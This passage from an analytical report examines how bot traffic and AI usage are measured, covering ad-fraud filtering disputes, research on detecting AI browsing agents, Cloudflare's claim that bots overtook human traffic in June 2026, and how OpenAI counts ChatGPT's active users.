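An older test gave a worse result. The fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought bot traffic for a website he had set up, and Integral Ad Science's filter caught 17% of it. The test covered only one site and used purchased bots, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter works on normal traffic.

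Ad-buying platforms can filter out declared bots. Adalytics found no ads from one such platform, Basis Technologies, in HTTP Archive's records for October 2024. Basis told Adalytics that it enforces the industry's bot list and blocks known data-centre addresses before it bids.

Adalytics looked only at bots, so its data can't show what share of all ads went to bots or how often filters blocked real people. Adalytics also declined to assign fault, because several companies handle each ad and any of them may ignore another's warning.

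The council replied on April 11. Most of its answer concerns when filtering happens. An ad platform can filter *pre-bid*, by checking the visitor before the auction that decides whose ad appears, or a measurement firm can remove the impression from the count afterwards. According to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), accredited firms must filter general invalid traffic afterwards but don't have to do so pre-bid. The council also advises caution about pre-bid blocking, since a bot can learn from being blocked.

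Pre-bid accreditation covers the lists and verdicts that a detection firm supplies, but not what an ad platform does with them. HUMAN had this accreditation, as did DoubleVerify, which checks ads for buyers. Integral Ad Science did not, and the council's auditors had never examined the publisher tool that Adalytics tested. The council added that a platform may mark a visitor as invalid and still show the ad, to avoid revealing that it has detected a bot. It thought this might explain a large majority of what Adalytics had seen.

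This is a good answer to part of the criticism, because an ad can reach a known bot and still be left out of the net count, and an advertiser who pays on that count then loses nothing. But the council hadn't tested each of Adalytics' examples, and its audits don't cover billing. It also conceded that a "material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

DoubleVerify called the Adalytics report "inaccurate and misleading". It said that ads reach self-declared bots every day for many reasons, and that it removes those ads from the impressions its clients pay for. It also accused Adalytics of leaving out contradictory data, Campaign Asia reported. Integral Ad Science also disputed the findings. But some buyers had reason to expect more than the council requires. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* reports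 that the Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, implied on its screens that the tools could filter declared bots in real time. Screens from two other platforms didn't suggest this.

The main open question is whether advertisers paid for these ads. Adalytics says log files and invoices from several large advertisers suggest they did, at least in some cases. The council believed the vendors probably had records of how they classified every example, and encouraged them to share these with clients and perhaps the public. Those records and the matching invoices could settle most of the argument.

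### A false number without any bots

Facebook's best-known counting error came from using the wrong denominator, which better bot detection would not have fixed. In September 2016 the company acknowledged that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching a video. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, instead of by the number of people who started the video.

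Suppose 1,000 people start a video. Of these, 400 leave after one second and the other 600 watch for 12 seconds on average. The total is 7,600 seconds, so the true average is 7.6 seconds. Dividing by 600 gives 12.7 seconds, which is 67% too high.

If each person watches once, the size of the overstatement depends only on the share of viewers who leave within three seconds. Publicis, a group of advertising agencies, told its clients that Facebook had put the overstatement at 60% to 80%. By the same arithmetic, 38% to 44% of viewers were leaving that early.

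The viewers were all real people. Facebook said the error hadn't affected what it charged, but advertisers could still have used the figure to decide how much to spend on video. In February 2017, Facebook agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council. Some advertisers sued, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Auditors have a good chance of finding this kind of mistake if they recalculate the published figure from the raw records, using the definition the company gives its customers. A figure such as "average messages per user" could be wrong in the same way if an AI company left out people who tried the product once and gave up, without disclosing it.

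### Why estimates of ad fraud differ so much

Researchers' estimates of exposure to ad fraud range from 2% to 90%, according to the *Compendium Of Ad Fraud Knowledge* from the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), an international trade group. The WFA itself warned that fraud would probably cost more than $50 billion a year by 2025. Juniper Research, a market analysis firm, expected $100 billion by 2023, and White Ops projected $5.8 billion for 2019.

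Part of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. White Ops counted bots in display, video and similar ads, while broader estimates of ad fraud can also include such things as bills for ads that never ran. The percentages also depend on which total the losses are compared with. White Ops' first estimate of $6.3 billion was 13% of the $48.3 billion in spending it was based on. The WFA put the following year's $7.2 billion at only about 5% of the whole digital market, because that market includes search and other advertising that the survey left out.

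It also matters whether an estimate covers attempted or successful fraud. In 2019 White Ops and the ANA put fraud attempts at 20% to 35% of all ad impressions over the year, well above the shares that advertisers paid for. Quoting the 35% as the share of ad money stolen would therefore seriously overstate the loss.

MediaPost's *Bot Fraud Estimated At $6.5B Globally In 2017, ANA Says* (2017) reports that extending the study participants' own results to the global market would have given a loss of $3.3 billion. The published figure of $6.5 billion is about twice that, so it must rest on an assumption that other advertisers were doing much worse. This is plausible, since many participants had taken part in earlier surveys and received advice on avoiding bots, but it means that about half of the published figure came from that assumption.

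Detection firms have an interest in making the threat look large, and they also need to show that their products work. Before the first ANA and White Ops survey had measured anything, its launch notice said that some marketers were wasting an estimated 25% to 50% of their digital spending on bots, according to HispanicAd's *Industry Study of Advertising Bot Fraud*. When the results were lower than some competitors' estimates, White Ops' chief executive said the competitors were "just marketing their products", as quoted in AdExchanger's *23% Of Video Impressions Are Fraudulent*. The 2019 report served both interests. It showed losses falling to $5.8 billion and estimated that they would have reached at least $14 billion without preventive measures.

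Two estimates of how much money the Methbot scheme took in differ widely. White Ops estimated $3 million to $5 million a day by multiplying the number of faked video views by typical ad prices. Prosecutors, who had to prove their case in court, alleged that businesses had paid more than $7 million over the life of the scheme. That minimum equals only about two days at White Ops' rate.

Publishers and ad platforms are paid for impressions, so they have reason to favour low estimates of bot traffic and narrow definitions of it. Advertisers want their money back, but a manager who bought millions of cheap views may not want to learn that half went to bots. In a WFA survey, 36% of respondents said they didn't know how exposed they were.

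### What carries over to AI usage figures

The known-bot test is probably the most useful method to borrow from advertising. A website owner could send the site a set number of visits by AI agents and see how many the analytics software reports as people. An AI company could run scripted accounts and check whether its weekly user count includes them. Neither test requires knowing how common bots are overall. Running them without warning would be best, given what happened in August 2014.

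In the 2015 survey, 30% of the advertisers accounted for 80% of the bots. Automated use of AI products may well be just as uneven across companies, in which case an industry average would be a poor estimate of any particular company's automated share.

But advertising's definition of invalid traffic suits advertisers better than it suits anyone measuring how much work people delegate to AI. According to Azad and Waters (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*, HUMAN sees tens of millions of ad auction requests a week that it associates with AI, and it filters all of them as general invalid traffic, even when the agent openly identifies itself.

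The biggest difference is that an advertiser can demand a correction. It loses money on a false count and can write protection into its contracts. The model terms in the 2014 report excuse the advertiser from paying for fraudulent traffic, require refunds within five days and let the advertiser's auditors inspect the seller's books. One participant in the 2015 survey refused in its contracts to pay for bots, monitored its ads continuously and, according to White Ops and ANA, effectively eliminated its losses.

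Few readers of AI adoption figures are in that position. A forecaster or civil servant who doubts a chatbot's weekly user count usually has no payment to withhold and no right to inspect the company's logs.

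## How automated traffic is detected and how much of it there is

Website operators and the networks that carry their traffic have logs that outsiders lack, but these logs only list requests, so operators have to infer whether a person made each one. Detection methods range from checking the name a visitor's software reports to analyzing mouse movements. The methods toward the latter end are generally harder and more expensive to use, but they can catch bots that simpler methods miss. Any estimate of the automated share of web traffic depends on these methods, because undetected bots are counted as people.

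### Names, addresses and signatures

The simplest check compares a visitor's *user agent*, a short line of text that names the software, with a list of known bots like the one the advertising industry uses. It detects bots that identify themselves but misses software agents that operate an ordinary browser.

Some visits also carry an AI assistant's name falsely. Forrester (2026), in *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, examined the traffic to a brand-new website and found that most visits under an AI assistant's name were false. At that rate, a count by name would overstate assistant traffic more than fivefold. This evidence comes from only one site, and the false share is probably lower on established sites, because few people ask an assistant about a site that has just opened. But a count by name can include many false visits and still miss real agents that use a browser's name.

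Checking internet addresses removes many bots that pose as something else. Large operators publish the addresses their bots use, so a server can reject a request labelled "Googlebot" that comes from any other address. Where no such list exists, a website can look up who holds the address, as the data-centre filters used in advertising do. Visits from a hosting company's addresses are more likely to be automated than visits from a home broadband provider's.

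Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents to websites they had built and looked up the agents' IP addresses. For ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, 88% of addresses belonged to hosting companies. For two other cloud services, the share was 1% or 2% in their normal modes, because their traffic came through home internet connections in the United States. Agents running on the user's own computer had the user's own address, so the lookup did not help identify them.

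Cloudflare's free bot-blocking feature let through simple scraping programs that identified themselves by name. Fayolle and colleagues think this happened because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation.

A signature is much stronger proof of identity than a name, because an impostor can copy the name but can't produce the signature. Under a scheme called *Web Bot Auth*, a bot's operator uses a secret key to sign part of each request, and the website checks the signature against the operator's public key. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) describes two groups of automated visitors that Cloudflare recognises. *Verified bots* are identified by signature or address. *Signed agents* are identified by signature and controlled by an end user.

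That second group is useful for studying AI adoption because it separates software working for a particular person from a company's crawler. But signing is voluntary. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, while *FP-Agent* lists OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't take part in the scheme. A count of signed agents is therefore a reliable minimum, but the true number is probably much higher.

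*FP-Agent* also tested seven agents against Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent from Meta that appears in Cloudflare's own directory of verified bots. The other six completed their tasks, although for three of them Cloudflare blocked some requests that carried the name of their maker's bot. The test covered only the free controls, and Cloudflare may use better methods to compile its statistics, but the results suggest that some agents are counted as human.

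### Fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a set of technical details that together point to a particular kind of software or machine. One such detail is the list of supported encryption methods that a browser sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Different software sends different lists, so a server can often detect that a simple script calling itself Chrome isn't Chrome. An agent operating a real copy of Chrome is harder to detect this way because its list can be identical to the one sent when a person uses Chrome.

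Once a page has loaded, a script can also read details from the browser, such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. In both *FP-Agent* and the study by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, which would be an odd combination on a home computer. Cloud agents are often easy to recognise because their operators run many copies of the same machine. An agent running in someone's own browser has that person's screen and fonts.

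Fayolle and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence contributes. Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, they sent six AI agents and six older scraping and browser-automation programs to their test sites. They also visited the sites by hand, which brought the total to 1,383 usable visits. They then left out the simplest scrapers and trained a classifier to name the tool or recognise a human, using 80% of the visits for training and the remaining 20% for testing. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

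Accuracy was 45% with the encryption details alone, 60% with addresses alone, 81% with the two together, and 93% with browser details alone. With everything combined, it reached 99.3%, or about two mistakes in each test set of 274 visits.

These figures don't show how often the classifier would mistake a person for a bot, because confusing one agent with another also counts as a mistake. A bigger weakness is that all the human visits came from the team's own two Linux computers. Some of the agents ran on the same machines, so the classifier couldn't distinguish those agents from people by hardware alone. But two computers don't represent the phones, old laptops and unusual browser settings of real visitors.

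The team also found that modes meant to make agents harder to detect often made them easier to detect, because they produced combinations of settings that ordinary browsers don't have. Yet some agents got past every defence in the experiment, including the puzzles websites use to block bots. An analyst may therefore be able to recognise an agent in the data afterwards even if the site let it in as a person.

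### Behaviour

The last kind of evidence is what a visitor does on the page. *FP-Agent* recorded this behavior on a purpose-built website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum thread. Seven agents made 1,000 runs each, and 56 students made 546 in total. The students moved the pointer along a continuous path and typed at an uneven pace. The agents' pointers appeared directly where the agents clicked, and several agents filled in a whole text box at once.

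The researchers report their classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its identifications that are right. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, above 0.99 using behaviour alone and 1.00 using both.

The results were worse when the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. This test is more realistic, since visitors to a real site do many things that aren't in the training data. Using behaviour alone, the classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details brought the score back up to between 0.93 and 0.97.

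Behaviour also takes time to observe. In the same experiment, the classifier needed about a minute to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. The median agent visit in *Proof-of-Agentness* lasted under 44 seconds, so many real visits would end before the classifier reached that point. A program that only downloads the text of a page produces no mouse movements, though the simpler checks usually catch such bots.

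*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Each agent and crawler made 30 runs through a small set of test pages. A classifier using only the timing of requests was right 86% of the time, but it was poor at recognising people, with an F1 score of 0.54. Accuracy was 77% using encryption details, 82% using the text sent with each request, and 100% using behaviour. The behaviour test left out the crawlers, which produce no behavioural data.

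Google's Gemini agent scored zero on both the encryption details and the request text because its traffic looked almost the same as that of Claude and ChatGPT. This matters a great deal when measuring which company's agents people are using, but little when measuring only the total automated share.

A perfect score on 30 people is limited evidence of accuracy, because a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would still make no mistakes on 30 people about once in 24 tries. The participants also used the researchers' laptop to protect their privacy, so the test covered a variety of people but very little variety in computers.

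| Study | Automated visitors | People | Best result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents and six older tools | The team itself, on two computers | 99.3% accuracy | Hardly any variety among the human visits |
| *FP-Agent* | Seven agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, on their own computers | F1 of 1.00, or 0.93 to 0.97 on an unseen task | Students from one university |
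| Kang and colleagues | Six agents and three crawlers, 30 runs each | 30 people, on a researcher's laptop | 100% accuracy | Few people and one computer |

None of the three teams tested its classifier on an agent missing from the training data, as a detection firm must do whenever a company releases a new one. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change. The laboratory scores suggest that today's agents leave recognisable traces, but they are weak evidence of how accurately a network sorts live traffic.

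Detectors also misclassify some people as bots. Osmonbekov reports that a study at the University of Bamberg found that detection systems partly blocked 7% to 15% of real traffic by mistake. Even a much lower error rate can distort a count of something rare. If 100,000 people and no agents visited a site, a detector that mislabeled 1% of people as agents would count 1,000 agents.

### The June 2026 crossover

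On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted that bots had passed human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history". In March he had told the SXSW conference in Austin that this would happen in 2027, according to The Dallas Express. His post said he had first expected it at the end of 2027, then in early 2027. He attributed the early crossover to the growth of agents, but said the data were messy and the exact date was unclear.

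Osmonbekov reported a bot share of 57.5% for June, but the measure varies too much from day to day for the decimal to mean much. Thubron, in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, put the share at about 56% and noted that it had been as high as 62% within the previous week.

Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* reports traffic as a share of requests for HTML pages. An HTML file holds the text and structure of a web page. A person's browser fetches it and then usually requests images, fonts and scripts, while many bots take only the HTML. Counting every request would therefore give people much more weight. Counting only HTML requests approximates the number of pages opened, which is a reasonable way to compare people with bots.

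*Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026) put bots at 30.5% of all web traffic in the first quarter of 2026, but at more than half of requests for HTML pages. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, pointed out that people still made up about two thirds of traffic on Prince's dashboard when it was set to all content. The post's criticism of the measure is fair, because the claim that bots have passed humans is true only of page requests.

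Prince's "first time" is hard to reconcile with figures his company had already published. According to Belson, bots other than Googlebot and AI crawlers made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. The gap reached 25 points in early June 2025, so people made at most 37.5% of requests and bots of all kinds made at least 62.5%. That is a larger share than bots had a year later, when Prince announced the crossover. On December 2, 2025, people made 47% of requests and bots made 53%.

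The mismatch may come from a change in what was being measured. Belson noted in 2025 that the bot share on Cloudflare's public dashboard covered all types of content, whereas the figure in the news in June 2026 covered only HTML pages. If Prince had the older series in mind when he made his forecasts, part of the surprise came from switching to a measure on which bots were already ahead. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than a sudden jump in June does.

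Other firms date the crossover to well before June 2026. Thales, a French technology group that sells security services, places it in 2023, according to Osmonbekov. Incapsula, a web security company whose business now belongs to Thales, had already measured a majority by 2013, when it reported that bots made 61.5% of visits to the websites it studied. Its later reports showed the share falling back below half. Firms have changed their samples and detection methods since then, so the 2013 figure doesn't prove that the web was more automated then than it is now.

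In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, who works with the company's AI partners, says that scrapers and search indexing have kept bots ahead of people for a long time. She calls the new figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

### What kinds of bots make the requests

Most automated requests in 2025 had little visible connection with AI. Belson reports that AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests over the year. Googlebot, which gathers pages both for Google's search index and for training its AI, made another 4.5%. Other bots made 44% of requests on December 2. These can include programs that check whether a site is working, track search rankings, or look for weaknesses to attack.

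AI bots mostly collected training data. At its peak, crawling for training was 32 times as large as fetching by bots when a user asks a chatbot a question. Weiss also found that 89.3% of AI crawling in early 2026 was for training. AI crawlers then made up 21.8% of bot traffic, up 4.2 percentage points in one quarter.

Prince may still be right that agents drove the increase in the months before June, since the detailed figures for 2025 end too early to test this. Agents that operate an ordinary browser could also be counted as "other" bots or as people. But these breakdowns contain no evidence that agents make up most of the 57.5%.

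One small part of the bot traffic follows people's use of AI fairly closely. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages in response to users' questions, sent up to 16 times as many requests at its 2025 peak as at the start of the year. Its traffic rose and fell with the working week and dropped between June and August, when many students and office workers were away. Belson takes the weekly pattern as a sign of growing use in schools and workplaces.

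The number of users is still hard to estimate from these requests. The request count could rise or fall with no change in the number of users if OpenAI changed how many pages ChatGPT fetches per question or how long it reuses stored copies.

Human traffic can grow even while bots' share of traffic rises. Cloudflare's index of internet traffic, which excludes bots, grew by 19% during 2025. But Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the site categories that AI companies crawl most heavily.

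Bot shares by country need careful reading because Cloudflare assigns each request to the place it comes from. A small place with many servers will therefore have a high bot share, even if its residents make little use of AI. Tom's Hardware found that Gibraltar had the highest bot share on Cloudflare's list, at 92.1% of its traffic, followed by Singapore and Iran at 76.4% each. In 2025, 40% of the world's bot traffic came from the United States, and Amazon's and Google's clouds together produced a quarter of the world total.

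### From requests to visitors

Bots can make most of the requests to a group of websites while remaining a tiny minority of visitors. Suppose that in one day 1,000 people visit the sites and open 20 pages each, while ten bots open 2,700 pages each.

| | Visitors | Page requests each | Total page requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Agents | 10 | 2,700 | 27,000 |
| Agents' share | 1% | | 57% |

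Counting every request changes the agents' share again. Suppose each page a person opens triggers two extra requests, for an image and a script, while agents fetch only the text. People then make 60,000 requests and agents still make 27,000, so the agents' share falls from 57% to 31% without any change in behaviour. These percentages are close to Cloudflare's two real figures by coincidence. A real page usually triggers more than two extra requests, and many bots fetch some of them too.

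The share of visitors who are agents can't be calculated from their share of requests without knowing the number of requests per visitor, which Cloudflare's headline figure doesn't include. If 1,000 agents had opened 27 pages each, they would also have made 27,000 requests, or 57% of the total, but they would have been half of the visitors.

People still account for most of the time spent online, Tom's Hardware points out, because someone can watch a video or scroll through a feed for an hour without opening many new pages.

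### How the published shares compare

Rudy Yang, the analyst who wrote PitchBook's report on agent traffic, told Osmonbekov that there is no standard measure because no company sees the whole web. Each firm counts the traffic on its own customers' sites, using its own detector and unit.

| Firm | Published share | Unit and period | Sample | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 57.5% bots | Requests for HTML pages, June 2026 | Sites on its network, over 20% of the web | Bot blocking and tools for charging AI crawlers |
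| Cloudflare | 30.5% bots | All web traffic, January to March 2026 | The same network | The same |
| Thales | 53% bots | Web traffic, 2026 report | Traffic its security products handle | Protection against bots |
| Cloudflare | 4.2% AI bots, without Googlebot | Requests for HTML pages, 2025 average | The same network | Bot blocking and tools for charging AI crawlers |
| TollBit | About 3% AI bots | Visits, end of 2025 | Publishers that use its service | A way for publishers to charge AI companies |

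The closeness of Thales's 53% to Cloudflare's 57.5% may be partly luck, because the two firms have different customers and only Cloudflare's figure is limited to HTML pages. Cloudflare's figure for all traffic is the more natural comparison, and it is far lower. A firm that mainly protects websites from attack may well have customers who attract more bots than most, which would raise the share of bot traffic it reports.

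The figures in the last two rows of the table are much smaller than the rest because they cover only AI bots. TollBit reported one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, which is 3% of the total when other bots are excluded. This is close to Cloudflare's 4.2%, although TollBit counts visits and Cloudflare counts requests. Multiplying Weiss's figures for early 2026 gives a similar result, with AI crawlers making up about 6.6% of all traffic on Cloudflare's network. These estimates of AI traffic are all in single digits and differ less than the headlines do.

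Every firm in the table earns money from customers who worry about bots. Cloudflare also wants AI companies to pay publishers through tools it supplies, and *Content Independence Day, one year on*, which used the "more than 50%" figure, promoted those tools. These commercial interests are more likely to affect which accurate figure a firm puts in the headline than to make it publish a false one. A firm that can choose between 57.5% and 30.5% has a reason to prefer the larger figure. Cloudflare's network is still probably the best single place to watch bot traffic, and the company publishes figures that undercut its chief executive's claim.

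A reasonable single estimate is that bots make somewhat more than half of page requests on Cloudflare's network. For AI bots alone, a few percent of requests is a better starting point. Both figures are shares of requests, not of visitors.

### Why agent traffic can grow by 7,851% and stay small

HUMAN Security reported that traffic from agents grew by 7,851% in a year. Osmonbekov explains that the figure covers agents that take actions on websites, such as clicking links and filling in forms. Over the same period, scraper traffic grew by 597%, and crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of all AI-driven traffic.

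Growth of 7,851% means that agent traffic became about 79.5 times as large, but agents can still make up less than 2% of AI-driven traffic. If they now make 2,000 of every 100,000 AI-driven requests, then a year earlier they would have made about 25.

Training crawlers would account for 67,500 of the 100,000 requests. If scrapers made another 30,500 after growing 597%, they started from about 4,400. Scrapers would then have added roughly 26,000 requests during the year and agents fewer than 2,000, although the agents' growth rate was 13 times as high.

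Agent traffic started from almost nothing because several of the main products were new. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and its Atlas browser that October. Some of the measured growth may also come from better detection, since a firm that learns to recognise an agent will start counting its traffic as agent traffic instead of human. Readers can't tell from HUMAN's growth rate alone how much better detection contributed.

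## Counts of active users

Chatbot companies can usually see which account sent a message, while websites have to guess who is behind a request. Counts of chatbot users therefore avoid many of the problems that affect web traffic figures. But they are still counts of accounts and browsers, and companies disclose little about how they treat multiple accounts belonging to one person or accounts run by scripts.

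### ChatGPT from 100 million to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT has one of the longest public series of active-user counts of any AI product. OpenAI and its executives have announced these counts in round numbers, usually at events or when raising money.

| Date | Weekly active users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| August 2024 | 200 million | OpenAI |
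| December 2024 | 300 million | Altman |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Altman |
| February 2026 | 900 million | OpenAI |
| July 31, 2026 | 1 billion, all products | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer |
| September 29, 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |
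| November 2, 2026 | 1.2 billion | Adam Fry, head of consumer products |

Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records Altman giving both the 2023 figure and the 800 million figure on stage. dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives the figures for March and August 2025, and Panto, a software vendor, lists the three figures before those.

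The July figure covers more products than the others. Friar wrote that OpenAI's "models now reach more than one billion active users". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), this included users of the coding agent Codex and a workplace product called ChatGPT Work as well as the chatbot. The added products make little difference to the total. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put OpenAI's coding and work products at 20 million weekly users in mid-August. Even if none of those people also used the chatbot, they would be only 2% of a billion.

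IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese report on Fry's remarks, says ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months. That growth came between the end of July and the end of September, since OpenAI had already given the 1.2 billion figure at its developer conference on September 29, as ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported that day. The published number has not changed since, though rounding could hide tens of millions of new users.

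The jump was sharp. ChatGPT had taken five months to grow from 900 million to a billion users. Students returning from their summer holidays could explain part of the increase, since Cloudflare's data for 2025 showed ChatGPT opening fewer web pages between June and August. Outsiders could not tell whether the increase came from more people using ChatGPT or from a change in what OpenAI counts.

News reports add errors of their own. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) changed Friar's "active users" to "people". BNN Bloomberg's report says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. Facebook announced its billion in October 2012, six years after it opened to the general public but more than eight after it launched at Harvard. That count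 was also monthly, not weekly.

### What OpenAI counts as active

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active if they sent at least one message in the previous seven days. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to Harvard (2025), or about 26 a week for each of the 700 million users that OpenAI reported at the time. That average could include many people who sent only one message.

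OpenAI applies this definition to its research charts. It probably uses a similar one for the headline count, but its public announcements don't include a definition.

A footnote to a paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists explains how the company counts ChatGPT users for its headline figure. OpenAI uses login details to count people who sign in, and *cookies*, small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later, to count those who don't. According to the paper, this method can count one person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that social media posts drew new attention to the footnote on December 4.

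Someone who uses ChatGPT with a personal account, with a work account, and on a tablet without signing in counts as three users. If they clear the tablet's cookies and use ChatGPT on it again in the same week, still without signing in, they count as four.

Radar Digital adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company began including logged-out visitors in its public figures, or whether it still uses the method in the footnote. If OpenAI added them partway through the series, some of the growth in the table came from the change in method.

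OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how it treats *scheduled tasks*, which are prompts that ChatGPT runs at set times. A person might set up a weekly news summary and never open it. If OpenAI's system logs the saved prompt as a new message each week, that person counts as an active user indefinitely. A script that sends a message also meets the published definition of an active user.

### What the research data leave out

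OpenAI has published more about what it excludes from its research data. Its *Download data and methodology* describes a sample of 100,000 conversations a month and lists which users the company removed. The charts of active users that OpenAI released in June 2026 follow somewhat different rules.

| Group | Sample of messages | June 2026 charts of active users | Headline weekly count |
|---|---|---|---|
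| Under-18s | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated, probably included |
| Banned accounts | Excluded | Not stated | Not stated, probably included up to the ban |
| People who opted out of model training | Excluded | Not stated | Not stated, probably included |
| Enterprise accounts | Excluded | Excluded | Not stated |
| Logged-out visitors | Excluded | Not stated | Apparently included by July 2025 |

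The entries marked "probably" are inferences. OpenAI has a privacy reason to keep researchers from seeing the data of minors and people who opted out of model training, but that reason doesn't apply to a simple count of users. A banned account may well have sent messages earlier in the week, and a company would have to go back and subtract it from the count.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts adoption in July 2025 at around 10% of the world's adults. The world has nearly 6 billion adults, so the headline figure of 700 million users would be about 12% of them. The difference may be rounding, or it may be an allowance for teenagers and duplicate accounts, in which case the 700 million includes both.

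The teenagers, people using office accounts and logged-out visitors excluded from the research sample very likely behave differently from the signed-in adults in it. Multiplying the headline count by a percentage from the sample, such as the share of messages about work, is therefore unreliable.

### AI inside other products

ChatGPT users have chosen to open ChatGPT. Google, Meta and Microsoft also count people who encounter AI in products they already use, which can make their totals several times larger.

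Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results, whether or not the searcher wants them. According to Samaa TV, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that they had about two billion monthly users, compared with 450 million for the company's Gemini chatbot app. The AI Overviews figure mostly measures how many people use Google Search.

In October 2025, Microsoft reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products, six times the 150 million it reported for its Copilot assistants. Meta announced a billion monthly users for its Meta AI assistant in May 2025. Most potential users could reach the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook without installing anything. In these announcements, neither company explained whether a person had to type a question, tap a button or only see a result to be counted as a user.

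A broad count is useful for estimating how many people AI-written text reaches, but it is a poor measure of how many have chosen to use AI. Adding it to ChatGPT's count would combine these two measures and count many people twice. Programs that check search rankings may also trigger AI summaries, and outsiders can't tell whether Google excludes such programs from its count of two billion.

Even two chatbots can be hard to compare. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* mentions Gemini's 950 million users in July 2026 next to ChatGPT's near-billion, as if the two were level. Gemini's figure is monthly, though, and ChatGPT's is weekly. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* includes an estimate, from Similarweb's data for August 2025, that ChatGPT has about 1.3 monthly users for every weekly one. If the same ratio held for Gemini, its 950 million would be about 730 million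 a week. (The ratio is also well below the two to one that Mobile Dev Memo suggested for ChatGPT.)

### One person with several accounts

For more than a decade, social networks have published estimates of how far their accounts outnumber their users in the risk warnings of their annual reports. In its report for 2021, Facebook estimated that duplicate accounts made up about 11% of its 2.9 billion monthly users. It defined a duplicate as an account that someone keeps in addition to their main one. Facebook based the estimate on a limited sample of accounts and warned that reviewing them required considerable judgement.

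The 11% figure could be too high for ChatGPT, because people have less reason to keep two identities on a chatbot than on a social network. It could also be too low, because a second account gives a person more messages under the free plan's limits, and many employees have both a work account and a personal one. Facebook also required people to log in, so its estimate includes nothing comparable to ChatGPT's cookie count.

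Facebook found that duplicate accounts were more common in developing markets, such as the Philippines and Vietnam. OpenAI's June 2026 charts show its fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, the share of duplicates would rise as ChatGPT spreads, and the number of accounts would grow somewhat faster than the number of people using it.

Software errors can also create duplicates. In 2019 Twitter began letting people link several accounts and switch between them. When someone used their main account, Twitter wrongly counted every linked account as active too. This overstated daily users by up to 1.9 million, which was less than 1% of the total. Twitter reported the figure to investors every quarter, but didn't correct the error until April 2022, three years later.

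Account sharing lowers the count of active users, because a family with one subscription or a small office that shares a password counts as one user. This probably offsets only a small part of the overcount from duplication, since free accounts are available and saved conversations are personal.

Meta now reports how many *people* use at least one of its apps, which it estimates by matching accounts that seem to belong to the same person. The estimate comes from a model and has a margin of error, but the number of people is the right thing to measure. An AI company could publish a similar estimate using much the same evidence, such as phone numbers, payment cards and devices.

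### Fake accounts and scripts

Facebook's 2021 report put *false accounts* at about 5% of monthly users. Some were profiles people had made for a pet or a business. The rest were accounts Facebook believed someone meant to use for spam or other abuse.

That 5% remained after Facebook had removed far more fake accounts. In the first three months of 2019 it disabled 2.2 billion, nearly as many as the 2.4 billion monthly users it reported. It caught most of them within minutes of registration, before they could count as active. The number of accounts ever registered on a service is therefore a nearly useless measure of how many people use it, and a count of active users depends heavily on how well the company filters out fake accounts.

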